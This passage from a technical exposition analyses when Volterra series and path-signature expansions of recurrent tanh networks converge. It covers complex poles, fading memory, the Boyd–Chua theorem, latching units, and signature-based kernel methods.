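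The whole table, in contrast, has full rank. Over 100 lags, its rank is 100, because each possible merging time adds a component that is not a combination of the others. A shorter approximation keeps only merges from the last $r$ steps. Its error is the original kernel delayed by $r$ steps and multiplied by $\lambda^r$, so this compression helps less when a unit has a longer memory. Ten components reduce the error to 0.6 percent of the kernel's largest entry when $\lambda = 0.6$, but the same accuracy takes about 100 components of this kind when $\lambda = 0.95$.

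With many units, the number of components could be much larger, unless training has made the network simpler than its size suggests. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarised the effect of context in a trained GRU with a few fixed matrices, which is some evidence that training can simplify a network.

### Cheap to evaluate, hard to read

A kernel method from machine learning can represent infinitely many Volterra terms with finite storage. (Here a "kernel" is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, not a Volterra kernel.) *A Kernel Method for Non-Linear Systems Identification* (Wan, Dodd and Harrison, 2003) uses an exponential kernel to model a Volterra series with finite memory and infinitely many orders. The Taylor series for the exponential of a dot product contains every power of the dot product, and so every monomial in the inputs. A weighted sum of these exponentials, one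 for each training example, therefore contains a coefficient for every monomial. Wan and colleagues point out that one can in principle recover any of these coefficients. Because there are infinitely many, one has to know in advance which ones to compute.

The individual numbers in a compressed format may also have no meaning on their own. In a tensor train, multiplying one table by any invertible matrix and the next table by its inverse leaves every coefficient unchanged, so the individual entries are partly arbitrary. Sums of rank-one tables are better in this respect, because under mild conditions a given table has only one such decomposition. However, the table itself is not unique, since a coefficient can be divided among its duplicate entries in many ways. Two fits could therefore give the same predictions with different curves.

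Symmetric tables avoid this ambiguity in theory, but when Martínez-Peña and Orús fitted one to strongly correlated inputs, rounding errors made the result clearly asymmetric. Text and most other natural sequences are also strongly correlated. Kernels derived from a network's weights do not have this problem, because deriving them involves no fitting.

A long list can also be readable if a few of its terms dominate. The biased unit with $\lambda = 0.6$ has 5,050 pairwise monomials over 100 lags, but the largest 39 account for 90 percent of the total size of the coefficients. The number needed to reach 90 percent grows roughly with the square of the memory length, so a unit with $\lambda = 0.95$ would need thousands. Another option at second order is to group the trees by the unit where they merge. A network of 100 units then has 100 diagrams, which are a lot of work to read but still manageable.

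The fact that a truncation takes little compute to run doesn't imply any of these options. The original network takes even less, with one multiplication by $W$ per step, and has no truncation error, but nobody can understand how it works by reading it.

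## When the series converges and when it cannot

In the two-step example, the partial sums approached the true state when both inputs were 0.5 and moved away from it when both were 1.0. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at 0.78, although nothing unusual happens in the network there. The series fails because of how the network would respond to complex-valued inputs, which it never receives.

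### Complex poles and the radius of one step

A Taylor series converges inside a circle in the complex plane. The circle's centre is the point of expansion, and its edge passes through the nearest point where the function stops being analytic. Since $\tanh a = \sinh a/\cosh a$, the difficulty for tanh is where cosh is zero. On the imaginary axis $\cosh(iy) = \cos y$, so tanh becomes infinite at $\pm i\pi/2$ and at every further odd multiple of $i\pi/2$. Such points are called poles. From a real preactivation $a$, the nearest pole is a distance $|a|$ away along the real axis and $\pi/2$ along the imaginary axis. The sigmoid is a tanh stretched by a factor of two, so its nearest poles are at $\pm i\pi$. The two radii are therefore

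$$\rho_{\tanh}(a) = \sqrt{a^2 + \pi^2/4}, \qquad \rho_{\sigma}(a) = \sqrt{a^2 + \pi^2}.$$

| Resting preactivation | Radius for tanh | Radius for the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 3.72 |

A saturated unit has the larger radius, but this does not make it close to linear, because the radius only determines whether the terms eventually shrink. For the unit resting at 2, a deviation of 0.5 is well inside the radius, yet the second-order term is almost half the size of the first-order one.

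A GRU also multiplies gates by states. Boyd and colleagues prove that the product of two Volterra series converges at least wherever both factors do, so these multiplications add no new singularities. The reset gate is harder to handle because it is inside the candidate's tanh, and complex values of the gate can make the preactivation equal a pole of tanh.

If an activation has corners, its Taylor series can converge everywhere and still give wrong values. Suppose a unit outputs its preactivation $a$ between −1 and 1 and clips it outside that range. Its Taylor series at zero is $a$, which converges everywhere but is wrong when $|a| > 1$. Similarly, Boyd and Chua point out that no Volterra series exactly represents a control system with such a clipping element for inputs that exceed the threshold.

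### How recurrence shrinks the radius

Consider the unbiased unit $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $0 < w < 1$ and $h_0 = 0$. We want the largest $r$ such that the series converges for every input sequence whose entries are all smaller than $r$ in absolute value.

Give the unit imaginary inputs, $x_t = i y_t$. Because $\tanh(i\theta) = i\tan\theta$, the state is then also imaginary, $h_t = i g_t$, with

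$$g_t = \tan(w g_{t-1} + y_t).$$

A term with $2k+1$ input factors is multiplied by $i^{2k+1} = (-1)^k i$, so the series for $g_t$ and $h_t$ have the same coefficients up to sign. The Taylor coefficients of tan and $w$ are all nonnegative, so the coefficients of $g_t$ are also nonnegative and equal the absolute values of those of $h_t$. In the two-step example, $1.8c - 2.211c^3 + 3.490c^5 - \dots$ becomes $1.8c + 2.211c^3 + 3.490c^5 + \dots$.

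It follows that the worst input of a given size is a constant one, since the sum of the absolute values of all terms is largest when every input is as large as allowed. That sum is $g_t$ for the constant input $y = r$. By a theorem of Alfred Pringsheim, a power series with non-negative coefficients has a singularity on the positive real axis at its radius of convergence. To find the radius, one can therefore raise $y$ from zero until $g_t$ first becomes infinite, which happens when the argument of the outermost tan reaches $\pi/2$. For one, two and three steps, the conditions are

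$$y = \tfrac{\pi}{2}, \qquad y + w\tan y = \tfrac{\pi}{2}, \qquad y + w\tan(y + w\tan y) = \tfrac{\pi}{2}.$$

Over many steps, $g_t$ stays finite only if it can settle at a fixed point $g = \tan(wg + y)$. Writing $\theta = wg + y$ turns this into $y = \theta - w\tan\theta$. As $\theta$ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises until $\cos^2\theta = w$ and then falls. If $y$ is above the peak, there is no fixed point to settle at, and $g_t$ grows until it blows up. The height of the peak is the radius for sequences of any length:

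$$R_\infty = \arccos\sqrt{w} - \sqrt{w(1-w)}.$$

| Steps | Radius for $w = 0.5$ | Radius for $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 | 1.571 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 0.476 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.147 |
| No limit | 0.285 | 0.064 |

The partial sums for a steady input of 0.1 did not settle because, for $w = 0.8$, that input is outside the long-run radius.

When $w$ is close to 1, the radius is approximately $\tfrac23(1-w)^{3/2}$. The unit's memory lasts roughly $1/(1-w)$ steps, so doubling the memory divides the radius by about 2.8. A unit with $w = 0.99$ has a memory of about 100 steps and a radius of only 0.00067.

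These figures are for the worst input, and the series can still converge for other inputs that are much larger. Suppose the unit with $w = 0.8$ receives a single input and then only zeros. The series for its state converges at every later step if the input is below 0.759, which is twelve times the limit for a steady input. Sparse inputs are therefore much easier to expand than sustained inputs of the same sign.

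### Bounds on the truncation error

Boyd and colleagues define the radius of a general Volterra series in a similar way. They add up the absolute values of all entries in each kernel, call the result $\|k_n\|$, and form the gain bound function

$$f(r) = \sum_{n} \|k_n\|\, r^n.$$

The series converges absolutely for inputs below the point where $f$ becomes infinite. For the single unit, $f$ is $g_t$ with a constant input. *Linearization of Time-Varying Nonlinear Systems Using A Modified Linear Iterative Method* (2014) gives the discrete-time version of this result for kernels that change with time, where each step has its own radius of convergence. A network that starts from rest has such kernels, because each new step adds another past input.

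Boyd and colleagues also bound the radius of one series substituted into another. The bound requires the inner series to converge and its largest possible output to lie within the outer series' radius. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* uses the same bound. For two steps of the unit, it gives $y + w\tan y < \pi/2$, which is the condition above. In general the bound is conservative, because positive and negative coefficients can cancel.

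The terms of $f$ above the highest order kept give a bound on the truncation error. With $w = 0.8$ and inputs no larger than 0.03, the third-order truncation stays within 0.00064 of the true state for sequences of any length. A steady input of 0.03 produces an error of 0.0005, so the bound is quite tight.

The tan recurrence also gives the two constants in Grigoryeva and Ortega's error bound: the radius $M$ of a ball of complex inputs and a limit $L$ on the outputs over that ball. For $w = 0.8$, $M = 0.064$ and $L = 0.5$, so their formula bounds the error by 0.022. This bound is correct but over thirty times looser, because it uses only $M$ and $L$ and not the individual kernels.

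### The network is stable where its series diverges

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if two copies of the unit start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them is multiplied by at most $w$ at every step. With $w = 0.8$, less than 1 percent of it remains after 21 steps. This holds for inputs of 0.01, 0.1 or 100, so the unit is stable both inside and outside the radius of convergence.

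Small disturbances to the unit's state decay faster under larger inputs. At zero, a disturbance is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Under a steady input of 0.1, the unit settles at 0.391, where the factor is $0.8(1 - 0.391^2) = 0.68$. The series diverges for this input even though the unit's memory is shorter than at zero.

Saturation does not explain the failure either. A steady input at the long-run radius of 0.064 produces a preactivation of only 0.29, where tanh differs from its argument by less than 3 percent and the one-step series converges quickly. But the small corrections accumulate over the unit's memory, so the first-order prediction for the state is 14 percent too high. Small preactivations at every step are therefore not enough to justify truncating the series for a whole sequence.

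Expanding around a different operating point can enlarge the radius of convergence. The settled state depends only on the sum of the bias and the steady input, and its nearest singularities are where this sum equals $\pm i R_\infty$. Expanding around a sum of $c$ instead of zero therefore gives a radius of $\sqrt{c^2 + R_\infty^2}$ for steady deviations. For $w = 0.8$, expanding around a steady input of 0.1 raises the radius from 0.064 to 0.119. The biased unit resting at 0.5, whose bias is 0.149, has a radius of 0.162. The limit may be smaller for deviations that vary over time.

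### Networks with many units

*Expansions for Nonlinear Systems*, a 1982 Bell Labs paper, reported the first proof that a large class of systems with any finite number of nonlinear elements has a locally convergent Volterra series. Convergence is therefore rarely in doubt for small enough inputs, but it is difficult to determine how small they must be.

For a tanh network with zero biases, the argument for one unit still gives a lower bound. Replace every weight with its absolute value and every tanh with tan, so that for one input number per step

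$$g_t = \tan\big(|W|\,g_{t-1} + |U|\,r\big).$$

The absolute value of each coefficient in the network's series is at most the corresponding coefficient of $g_t$, because paths and trees with opposite signs can only cancel. If every entry of $g_t$ stays finite as $r$ increases from zero to some value, the series converges for all inputs up to that value. For a unit with a bias, tan must be replaced by the series formed from the absolute values of tanh's Taylor coefficients at the resting preactivation $a$, which has a radius of convergence of $\sqrt{a^2 + \pi^2/4}$. The continuous-time version has a comparable condition on the size of the weights.

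In the two-unit network from the beginning, this method guarantees convergence for inputs up to 0.090, for sequences of any length. With a steady input, the series fails to converge at about 0.34. The true worst-case radius is between these numbers. The gap comes from the single negative weight, −0.3, which the method treats as positive. This replaces $W$, whose eigenvalues have absolute value 0.6, with $|W|$, whose largest eigenvalue is 0.8.

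In large networks the gap can make the bound useless. If the weights of $d$ units are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, the largest eigenvalue of $|W|$ is about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$. With 100 units, if the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$ is 0.8, the largest eigenvalue of $|W|$ is about 6.4. The bound guarantees a positive long-run radius only if the latter is below 1, so it guarantees nothing for long sequences here, although the actual series may well converge.

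*A new convergence analysis for the Volterra series representation of nonlinear systems* (Zhu and Lang, 2019) derives another criterion for discrete-time models that feed past outputs back into the next step. This criterion also relies on a function that bounds the output.

### Fading memory

Another kind of result assumes fading memory rather than small inputs or a convergent Taylor series. Boyd and Chua define fading memory by comparing two input histories, giving more weight to recent differences.

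Let $\omega(k)$ be a positive weight that decreases to zero as the lag $k$ grows. A system has fading memory on a set of input sequences if, for every sequence $x$ in the set and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that any other sequence $x'$ in the set with

$$\max_{k \ge 0}\; \omega(k)\,|x_{t-k} - x'_{t-k}| < \delta$$

gives a present output within $\varepsilon$ of the output for $x$. (For an infinite past, the maximum should strictly be a supremum.) Two histories can therefore be very different long ago and still have to give nearly the same output.

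The tanh unit with $w$ between 0 and 1 has this property. Comparing two copies step by step gives

$$|h_t - h'_t| \;\le\; w^t\,|h_0 - h'_0| + \frac{1}{1-\sqrt w}\,\max_{0 \le k < t}\, w^{k/2}\,|x_{t-k} - x'_{t-k}|.$$

The first term is the influence of the starting state, and the second has the weight $\omega(k) = w^{k/2}$. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) uses an inequality of this form to define fading memory for continuous-time systems with an internal state. It shows that the inequality holds for bounded inputs in any time-invariant system with a standard stability property that limits how far apart two trajectories can get. For discrete-time networks, Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that fading memory holds for all bounded inputs if the norm of $W$ times the steepest slope of the activation is below 1.

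### The theorem of Boyd and Chua

In discrete time, the theorem has three conditions. The system must be time-invariant, the inputs must not exceed some bound $M$, and the system must have fading memory on the set of all such inputs. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are a number of lags $m$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

$$\big|\,y_t - p(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-m+1})\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

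at every time and for every allowed input. This polynomial is a Volterra series with finitely many terms. The bound $M$ can be as large as one likes, and the system does not have to be smooth. In continuous time, Boyd and Chua also limit how fast the input can change. Earlier results of this type covered only finite stretches of time.

The tanh unit with $w = 0.8$ illustrates the theorem. Setting its state from 21 steps ago to zero changes the present state by less than 0.01. The present state is then a continuous function of the 21 bounded inputs received since, and polynomials can approximate any such function as closely as desired.

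The general proof follows the same idea. Boyd and Chua show that the set of bounded input histories is compact if distances are measured with the weight $\omega$, meaning that every sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to a history in the set. This would be false if distance were just the largest difference between entries, because a single pulse moved further and further into the past would never get closer to the zero history. With the weight, its distance from the zero history goes to zero. The individual past inputs are continuous functions on this compact set, and any two different histories differ in at least one of them. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials in finitely many past inputs can therefore approximate every continuous function on the set, and fading memory means that the output is such a function. Time invariance extends the approximation from one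 moment to all others.

The proof doesn't use derivatives at zero, so the polynomial need not have the Taylor coefficients. One step of tanh on the interval from −2 to 2 shows the difference. The Taylor cubic $a - 0.333a^3$ gives −0.667 at $a = 2$, where the true value is 0.964. The cubic $0.855a - 0.093a^3$ matches tanh at 0, ±1 and ±2. Having a slope of 0.855 at zero, instead of tanh's slope of 1, lets it stay within 0.065 of tanh over the whole interval.

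Boyd and Chua also describe a system with fading memory but no exact Volterra series, a detector that measures the recent root-mean-square size of a signal. For a constant input $c$, its output is $|c|$, which has a corner at zero and therefore no Taylor series there. To approximate the detector, they keep the mean-square part, which is an exact second-order Volterra term, and replace the square root with a polynomial that is accurate over the required range.

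A tanh unit with $w = 1$ behaves similarly. If two copies differ by $D$ and receive the same input, they differ by at most $2\tanh(D/2)$ after the next step, so the difference shrinks to zero and the unit has fading memory for bounded inputs. But its long-run radius is zero, because under a small steady input $x$ it settles near $\sqrt[3]{3x}$, which has infinite slope at zero. For example, an input of 0.001 moves it to about 0.144. The theorem applies to this unit even though its long-run Taylor series does not exist.

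However, the approximation may require a great deal of computation. The unit with $w = 1$ can need about 60,000 steps to forget an old state to within 0.01, compared with 21 for $w = 0.8$. Grigoryeva and Ortega point out that for bounded inputs, fading memory does not depend on the choice of weight, so one cannot infer from this property alone how quickly the system forgets.

The form of the approximation is also a problem for anyone looking for a circuit, because the polynomial takes a list of recent inputs and has no recurrent nonlinearity. Boyd and Chua's more general construction is a linear recurrence followed by a polynomial, so the equation for the state is linear, as Bainier and colleagues note. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) describes the same separation into stable linear dynamics and a static nonlinear readout. Such a model can match every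 output of a tanh network without containing any of the steps where the network combines its inputs. An intervention on one of the network's units may therefore have no counterpart in the model.

The theorem also does not provide the polynomial. Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding one from input and output measurements, and *Exponentially Fading Memory Signature* (2025) still calls finding an explicit series a challenge.

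### When a unit latches

Fading memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of approximation. Every finite Volterra series with summable kernels has fading memory, and any system that such series can approximate arbitrarily well over all bounded inputs must have it too.

A tanh unit with $w$ above 1 can retain the effect of a single input indefinitely. With $w = 1.5$ and no input, the unit can rest at either 0.859 or −0.859. If it starts at −0.859, a pulse of 1.2 moves it to −0.088, and it then returns to −0.859. A pulse of 1.4 moves it to 0.112, and it then rises to 0.859 and stays there. The threshold between the two outcomes is a pulse of about 1.29. However long ago the pulse arrived, its size still determines which of the two resting states, 1.72 apart, the unit is in.

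No polynomial in the last $m$ inputs can reproduce this. Once the pulse is more than $m$ steps old, the polynomial has the same value for both histories, so its error is at least 0.859 for one of them. An infinite Volterra series cannot reproduce it either. Boyd and colleagues prove that if two inputs within the radius of convergence approach each other over time, the outputs must too. Here the inputs are identical after the pulse, but the outputs stay apart.

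Boyd and Chua use the same reasoning for a device that outputs the largest input it has received so far. After a pulse of height 1, its output stays at 1. The output of a Volterra series must return to its value before the pulse, so its error is at least 0.5 either before the pulse or after it. The device is continuous in the ordinary sense, since a small change in the whole input causes only a small change in its output, but it lacks fading memory.

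The formula for the radius helps explain what changes at $w = 1$. For $w$ below 1, the long-run response to a steady input has singularities at the imaginary inputs $\pm iR_\infty$. They meet at zero when $w = 1$ and move apart along the real axis when $w$ is larger, to

$$x = \pm\Big(\sqrt{w(w-1)} - \operatorname{arccosh}\sqrt{w}\Big).$$

For $w = 1.5$, the singularities are at ±0.208, where a real input can reach them. A steady input above 0.208 removes the lower resting state, and the unit jumps to the upper one. For steady inputs, 0.208 is also the radius of convergence around either resting state, so the series fails at the same input size at which the unit can switch. For $w$ below 1, the network's behaviour does not change when the input passes the radius.

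Near either resting state, the unit still has fading memory for small enough inputs. Boyd and Chua note that this holds near any well-behaved stable equilibrium. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove a version for recurrent networks. Their example, a unit with the activation $a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ and a recurrent weight above 1, has two stable states, with a well-defined map from input histories to states near each one. They conclude that global fading memory is a structural property, while local fading memory depends mostly on the input. The effect of the past also fades in the tanh unit with $w = 1.5$ if its inputs never drop below 0.25, because only the upper state is then available.

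Neither of the series around the two resting states can provide a rule for switching between them, since the rule has to apply exactly where they stop being valid. In *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, Boyd and Chua (1985) acknowledge the restriction more generally, noting that the class of circuits with fading memory is very wide but leaves out those that show "truly nonlinear behavior".

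### Counters, line attractors and parity

A system without fading memory can still have a simple series. The counter $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ adds up its inputs. Starting from zero, its state after $t$ steps is exactly $x_1 + \dots + x_t$, which is a first-order series. Boyd and Chua prove that a linear time-invariant system has fading memory exactly when it has a kernel whose absolute values have a finite sum. The counter's kernel is 1 at every lag, so the counter lacks fading memory, and no fixed-length window of recent inputs is enough to approximate its state. The lack of fading memory causes no difficulty for finite sequences.

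A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points along which a network can store a number. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found one in their sentiment networks. An input that moves the state along the line has a lasting effect, as in a counter, although in a trained network the line is usually only approximate, so the stored value drifts slowly. A single unit with $w$ near 1 has a tiny radius of convergence, but the network may allow larger inputs because units along a line attractor can compensate for each other's saturation. Whether a low-order series works for a 200-word review depends on how much curvature accumulates over those 200 steps, which one has to measure in the network.

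The parity update $h_t = x_t h_{t-1}$ is a much worse case. It turns a constant input of −1 into a state that alternates between 1 and −1. Boyd and colleagues prove that a Volterra series cannot produce this alternation from a constant input within its radius of convergence, because an input that repeats every $T$ steps must eventually produce an output that also repeats every $T$ steps. For a finite sequence starting from $h_0 = 1$, the exact expansion is the product of all $t$ inputs, so every truncation below order $t$ is zero.

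## The continuous-time version: iterated integrals of the input

A discrete Volterra kernel has an entry for every combination of lags, so it grows with the length of the sequence. If the input changes little from one step to the next, one can instead treat it as a curve and write the network's output in terms of integrals of that curve. The list of integrals is the same for any number of steps and any network, and only their coefficients depend on the weights.

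### Path signatures

Suppose a point moves in the plane with coordinates $X^1$ and $X^2$. Its total displacement shows where it ended up but not how it got there. The double integral

$$S^{(1,2)} = \iint_{u<v} dX^1_u\, dX^2_v$$

multiplies each small movement in the first coordinate by each later small movement in the second, and adds up the products. Here are three ways of getting from (0, 0) to (1, 1):

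| Path | $S^{(1)}$ | $S^{(2)}$ | $S^{(1,2)}$ | $S^{(2,1)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, then north | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North, then east | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight diagonal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the first path, all the eastward movement comes before the northward movement, so $S^{(1,2)}$ is 1 and $S^{(2,1)}$ is 0. Going north first swaps the two values. On the diagonal, half of the pairs of eastward and northward movements come in each order, so both values are 1/2. The last two columns always add to the product of the first two, because every pair happens in one order or the other. Their difference is twice the signed area between the path and the diagonal.

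Integrals over three or more ordered times work the same way. The list of coordinates, such as (1,1,2), is called a word, and its length is called its level. With $d$ coordinates, there are $d^k$ words at level $k$. The path signature is the collection of the integrals for all words. Kuo-Tsai Chen introduced it in the 1950s.

The signature does not depend on how fast the point moves. For a path with only one coordinate, this leaves very little, since the integral at level $k$ is just the total change to the power $k$, divided by $k!$. An input that rises and then returns to its starting value has the same signature as one that never moved. The usual remedy is to add time as another coordinate. If the input $X$ starts at zero and the interval runs from 0 to 1, then

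$$S^{(x,t)} = \int_0^1 X_v\,dv, \qquad S^{(x,t,t)} = \int_0^1 (1-v)\,X_v\,dv.$$

The second integral weights each value of the input by its lag, and every further $t$ in the word raises the power of the lag by one. Finitely many of these words are enough to build any first-order kernel that is a polynomial in the lag, but an exponentially fading memory requires infinitely many.

Adding time also means that quite different lists of coefficients can describe the same function if the network's output matters only at the end of the interval. On an interval of length 1, $S^{(t,x)} + S^{(x,t)} = S^{(x)}$, so adding any number to the coefficients of $S^{(t,x)}$ and $S^{(x,t)}$ and subtracting it from the coefficient of $S^{(x)}$ leaves the output unchanged.

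### A tanh network as a linear function of the signature

Fermanian, Marion and colleagues (2021), in *Framing RNN as a kernel method*, connect the signature to recurrent networks. They study the residual network

$$h_j = h_{j-1} + \tfrac1T \tanh(W h_{j-1} + U x_j + b), \qquad j = 1,\dots,T,$$

where the inputs are samples of a curve $X$ at $T$ evenly spaced moments. As $T$ grows, the network approaches the differential equation $dH_s = \tanh(W H_s + U X_s + b)\,ds$. They prove that the states of the two differ by at most $c_1/T$, where $c_1$ does not depend on $T$.

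The signature applies to equations driven by changes in the input, of the form $dH = \sum_i F^i(H)\,dX^i$, but here the input is inside the tanh. Fermanian and colleagues rewrite the equation in this form by storing a copy of the current input in the state and adding time to the driving path. The tanh then depends only on the enlarged state and multiplies the time increment $ds$.

The Taylor expansion now proceeds by repeated correction. To first approximation, the state changes by $F^i(H_0)$ times the change in $X^i$. But $F^i$ itself changes as the state moves, and correcting for this with the Jacobian of $F^i$ brings in the second-level integrals. Correcting the correction brings in the third level, and so on. After $N$ levels,

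$$H_s^N = H_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k} S^{(i_1,\dots,i_k)}_{[0,s]}\; F^{i_1}\star\dots\star F^{i_k}(H_0),$$

where $F \star G$ is the Jacobian of $G$ times $F$, and one evaluates the products from right to left. The integrals depend only on the input. The coefficients depend only on the weights and the starting state.

For a single unbiased unit, $dH = \tanh(wH + X)\,ds$, starting from zero, the expansion up to level four is

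$$H \approx S^{(x,t)} + w\,S^{(x,t,t)} + w^2 S^{(x,t,t,t)} - 2\,S^{(x,x,x,t)}.$$

The first three terms begin the linear response, and the last is the cubic correction, whose coefficient is the third derivative of tanh at zero. The order of a term, as in a Volterra series, is the number of $x$'s in its word, whereas its level also counts the $t$'s. Truncating the signature at a given level therefore limits both the order and the detail of the memory. In this unit, the level-four truncation includes the cube of each input value but no interactions between inputs at different times, which first appear at level five.

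### The error bound and the test with random networks

If the driving path has $d$ coordinates, including time, the error after $N$ levels is at most

$$\|H_s - H_s^N\| \le \frac{d^{N+1}}{(N+1)!}\,\Lambda_{N+1},$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is the size of the largest level-$k$ coefficient over all states within the bound that Fermanian and colleagues derive for the network. The factorial looks reassuring, but the coefficients can grow just as fast. To control them, Fermanian and colleagues assume that the $k$-th derivative of the activation never exceeds $a^{k+1}k!$ for some constant $a$. They show that this holds with $a = 4$ for tanh and $a = 2$ for the logistic function (the sigmoid). The factorials then cancel, and the bound becomes

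$$\sqrt2\,a\,d\,\left(\frac{8a^2 d\,\|(W\;U)\|_F}{1-L}\right)^{N}.$$

Here $L$, which must be below 1, is an upper limit on the length of the input path, and the Frobenius norm $\|(W\;U)\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in $W$ and $U$. The bound shrinks with every level if

$$\|(W\;U)\|_F < \frac{1-L}{8a^2 d}.$$

At half this limit, each further level halves the bound. For two inputs plus time, however, the limit is only about 0.010 for logistic units and 0.0026 for tanh units, and the factor $1-L$ lowers both further.

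Fermanian and colleagues tested the expansion on 1,000 random networks with two hidden units, using a two-dimensional spiral as input. The error fell exponentially as $N$ increased, and it fell more slowly in networks with larger weights. With logistic units, convergence is guaranteed only for weight norms up to 0.01, but the expansion also converged above that limit. Standard random initialisation gives networks of this size a norm of around 1, far above the limit.

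Part of the gap comes from the choice of $a$. Writing tanh as a sum over its complex poles shows that $a = 1$ is enough for both activations, which raises the limit 16-fold for tanh and fourfold for the logistic function. For tanh with two inputs and time, the limit is then about 0.04, still far below the weights in the test. The test also used an easy case, two-unit networks and a smooth spiral, so it shows that the bound is pessimistic but not how reliable the expansion is in a large trained network.

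The residual network changes each unit by at most 1 over the entire sequence, whereas an ordinary tanh network can replace its whole state in one step. GRUs and LSTMs fit the same form only after one divides their step-by-step changes by $T$, which makes them different networks. Making the update $T$ times larger would undo the division, but $c_1$ grows exponentially with the steepness of the update, so the bound would become useless for long sequences.

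Text also violates the assumption about the input. With one-hot words, each change of word moves the input by $\sqrt2$, so a sequence of 100 words, each different from the one before, traces a path of length 141. Dividing the inputs by 282 would reduce the length to 0.5, but multiplying $U$ by 282 to compensate would break the condition on the weights. Fermanian and colleagues acknowledge that in their theory the path length, not $T$, determines how hard a long sequence is.

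They did use the coefficients without interpreting them individually, by penalising their overall size up to level three during training. The networks had 32 tanh units and were trained on 50 examples to tell which way a spiral turns. Those trained with the penalty seemed to withstand adversarial changes to the input better. In the run they show, the weight norms were similar with and without the penalty, but the sizes of the coefficients were very different. The total size of the coefficients therefore measures something the total size of the weights doesn't, but it does not show which inputs the network combines.

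### Kernels from a network without input

In *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, Soon Hoe Lim derives the series for continuous-time networks with noise. The state follows

$$dh_s = \big({-\Gamma h_s} + \tanh(W h_s + b) + C u_s\big)\,ds + \sigma\,dB_s,$$

where $\Gamma$ makes the state decay, $u$ is the input and $B$ is random noise. The output is the average of some function $f(h_s)$ over the noise. Instead of the state, Lim expands its probability distribution in powers of the input's size. Each order drives the next, as in the discrete kernel recursion.

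The result is a Volterra series whose kernels are correlation functions of the undriven network. A correlation function is the average product of two quantities measured at different times, here while the network runs on noise alone. One unit without a tanh shows the idea:

$$dh_s = -\gamma h_s\,ds + u_s\,ds + \sigma\,dB_s.$$

Without input, the average product of two states a time $\tau$ apart is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2\gamma}e^{-\gamma\tau}$. Dividing by the variance, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2\gamma}$, gives $e^{-\gamma\tau}$, which is the unit's response to an input at lag $\tau$. One can therefore predict the unit's response to an input from its fluctuations without input. Physicists call this a fluctuation–dissipation relation.

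If a nonlinear network's undriven distribution has settled to a density $\rho$, the first-order kernel is the correlation between the present output and the gradient of $-\log\rho$ at the earlier state, so the correlation between states is not enough. This gradient is hard to estimate when the network has many units, and higher-order kernels need further derivatives. The kernels describe the average response of the noisy network. They can differ from the kernels of the same network without noise, because noise spreads the preactivations along the tanh and lowers its average slope. Lim proves convergence only for sufficiently small inputs and gives no general numerical limit on their size.

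Under a further assumption, Lim rewrites the series as a sum of coefficients times iterated integrals of the input, weighted by powers of time. The coefficients depend on the undriven network and the integrals depend on the input, so the two are separated much as they are in Fermanian and colleagues. The series keeps this form when one network feeds into another. But as with the discrete kernels, we cannot tell from Lim's kernels which units or connections produced a response.

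### The Volterra signature

A decaying memory is awkward to express in the ordinary signature because it takes infinitely many powers of the lag. Hager, Harang and colleagues (2026), in *The Volterra signature*, build the decay into the integrals. They choose a memory kernel $K(t,s)$, which sets how much a change in the input at time $s$ still counts at time $t$. At the second level, the integral becomes

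$$\iint_{u<v<t} K(t,v)\,K(v,u)\;dX^i_u\,dX^j_v.$$

The earlier movement fades until the later one occurs, and their product then fades until the present. If $K$ is always 1, this is the ordinary signature. In the example of the moving point, suppose each leg takes one unit of time and $K$ halves with every unit. Going east and then north gives first-level values of 0.36 for east and 0.72 for north, and going north and then east swaps them. The first level now depends on the order of the movements, whereas the ordinary signature gives 1 and 1 for both routes.

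With an exponential kernel, $K(t,v)K(v,u) = K(t,u)$, so a second-level interaction decays only with the lag of the older input. The second-order kernel of a biased tanh unit also has a part that decays with the sum of the lags, so even a single tanh unit is not just one entry of the Volterra signature.

Hager and colleagues prove that the Volterra signature determines the kernel-weighted path once a suitable coordinate, such as time, is added. Nonlinear functions of finitely many entries can therefore approximate any continuous function on a compact set of paths. Linear functions are enough for exponential kernels, but whether they are enough for other kernels is an open question. The proof that they are enough for the ordinary signature uses the fact that a product of two entries is a sum of other entries, as in $S^{(1)}S^{(2)} = S^{(1,2)} + S^{(2,1)}$, but the Volterra signature generally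 has no such simple rule.

They also show that the expansion converges for inputs of any size, under mild conditions on $K$, if the system is linear in its state. Tanh networks are not linear in their state, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

The companion paper, *Computational aspects of the Volterra Signature* (2026), separates the integrals for piecewise linear paths into weights, which depend only on the kernel, and products of the input's increments. Computing the signature generally takes time quadratic in the number of steps, but only linear time for exponential kernels. With exponential kernels, the first level is the same kind of linear memory as in state-space models such as S4. The Volterra signature gets its nonlinearity by multiplying inputs, rather than by stacking layers as those models do.

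In their first experiment, Hager and colleagues fitted a linear function of the entries up to level six to a simulated random process with memory. They trained on the first half of the time interval and measured the mean squared error on new samples.

| Features | Error on the first half | Error on the whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | 0.00023 | 2.94 |
| Volterra signature, true kernel | 0.00006 | 0.0012 |
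| Volterra signature, fitted exponential kernel | 0.00014 | 0.0124 |

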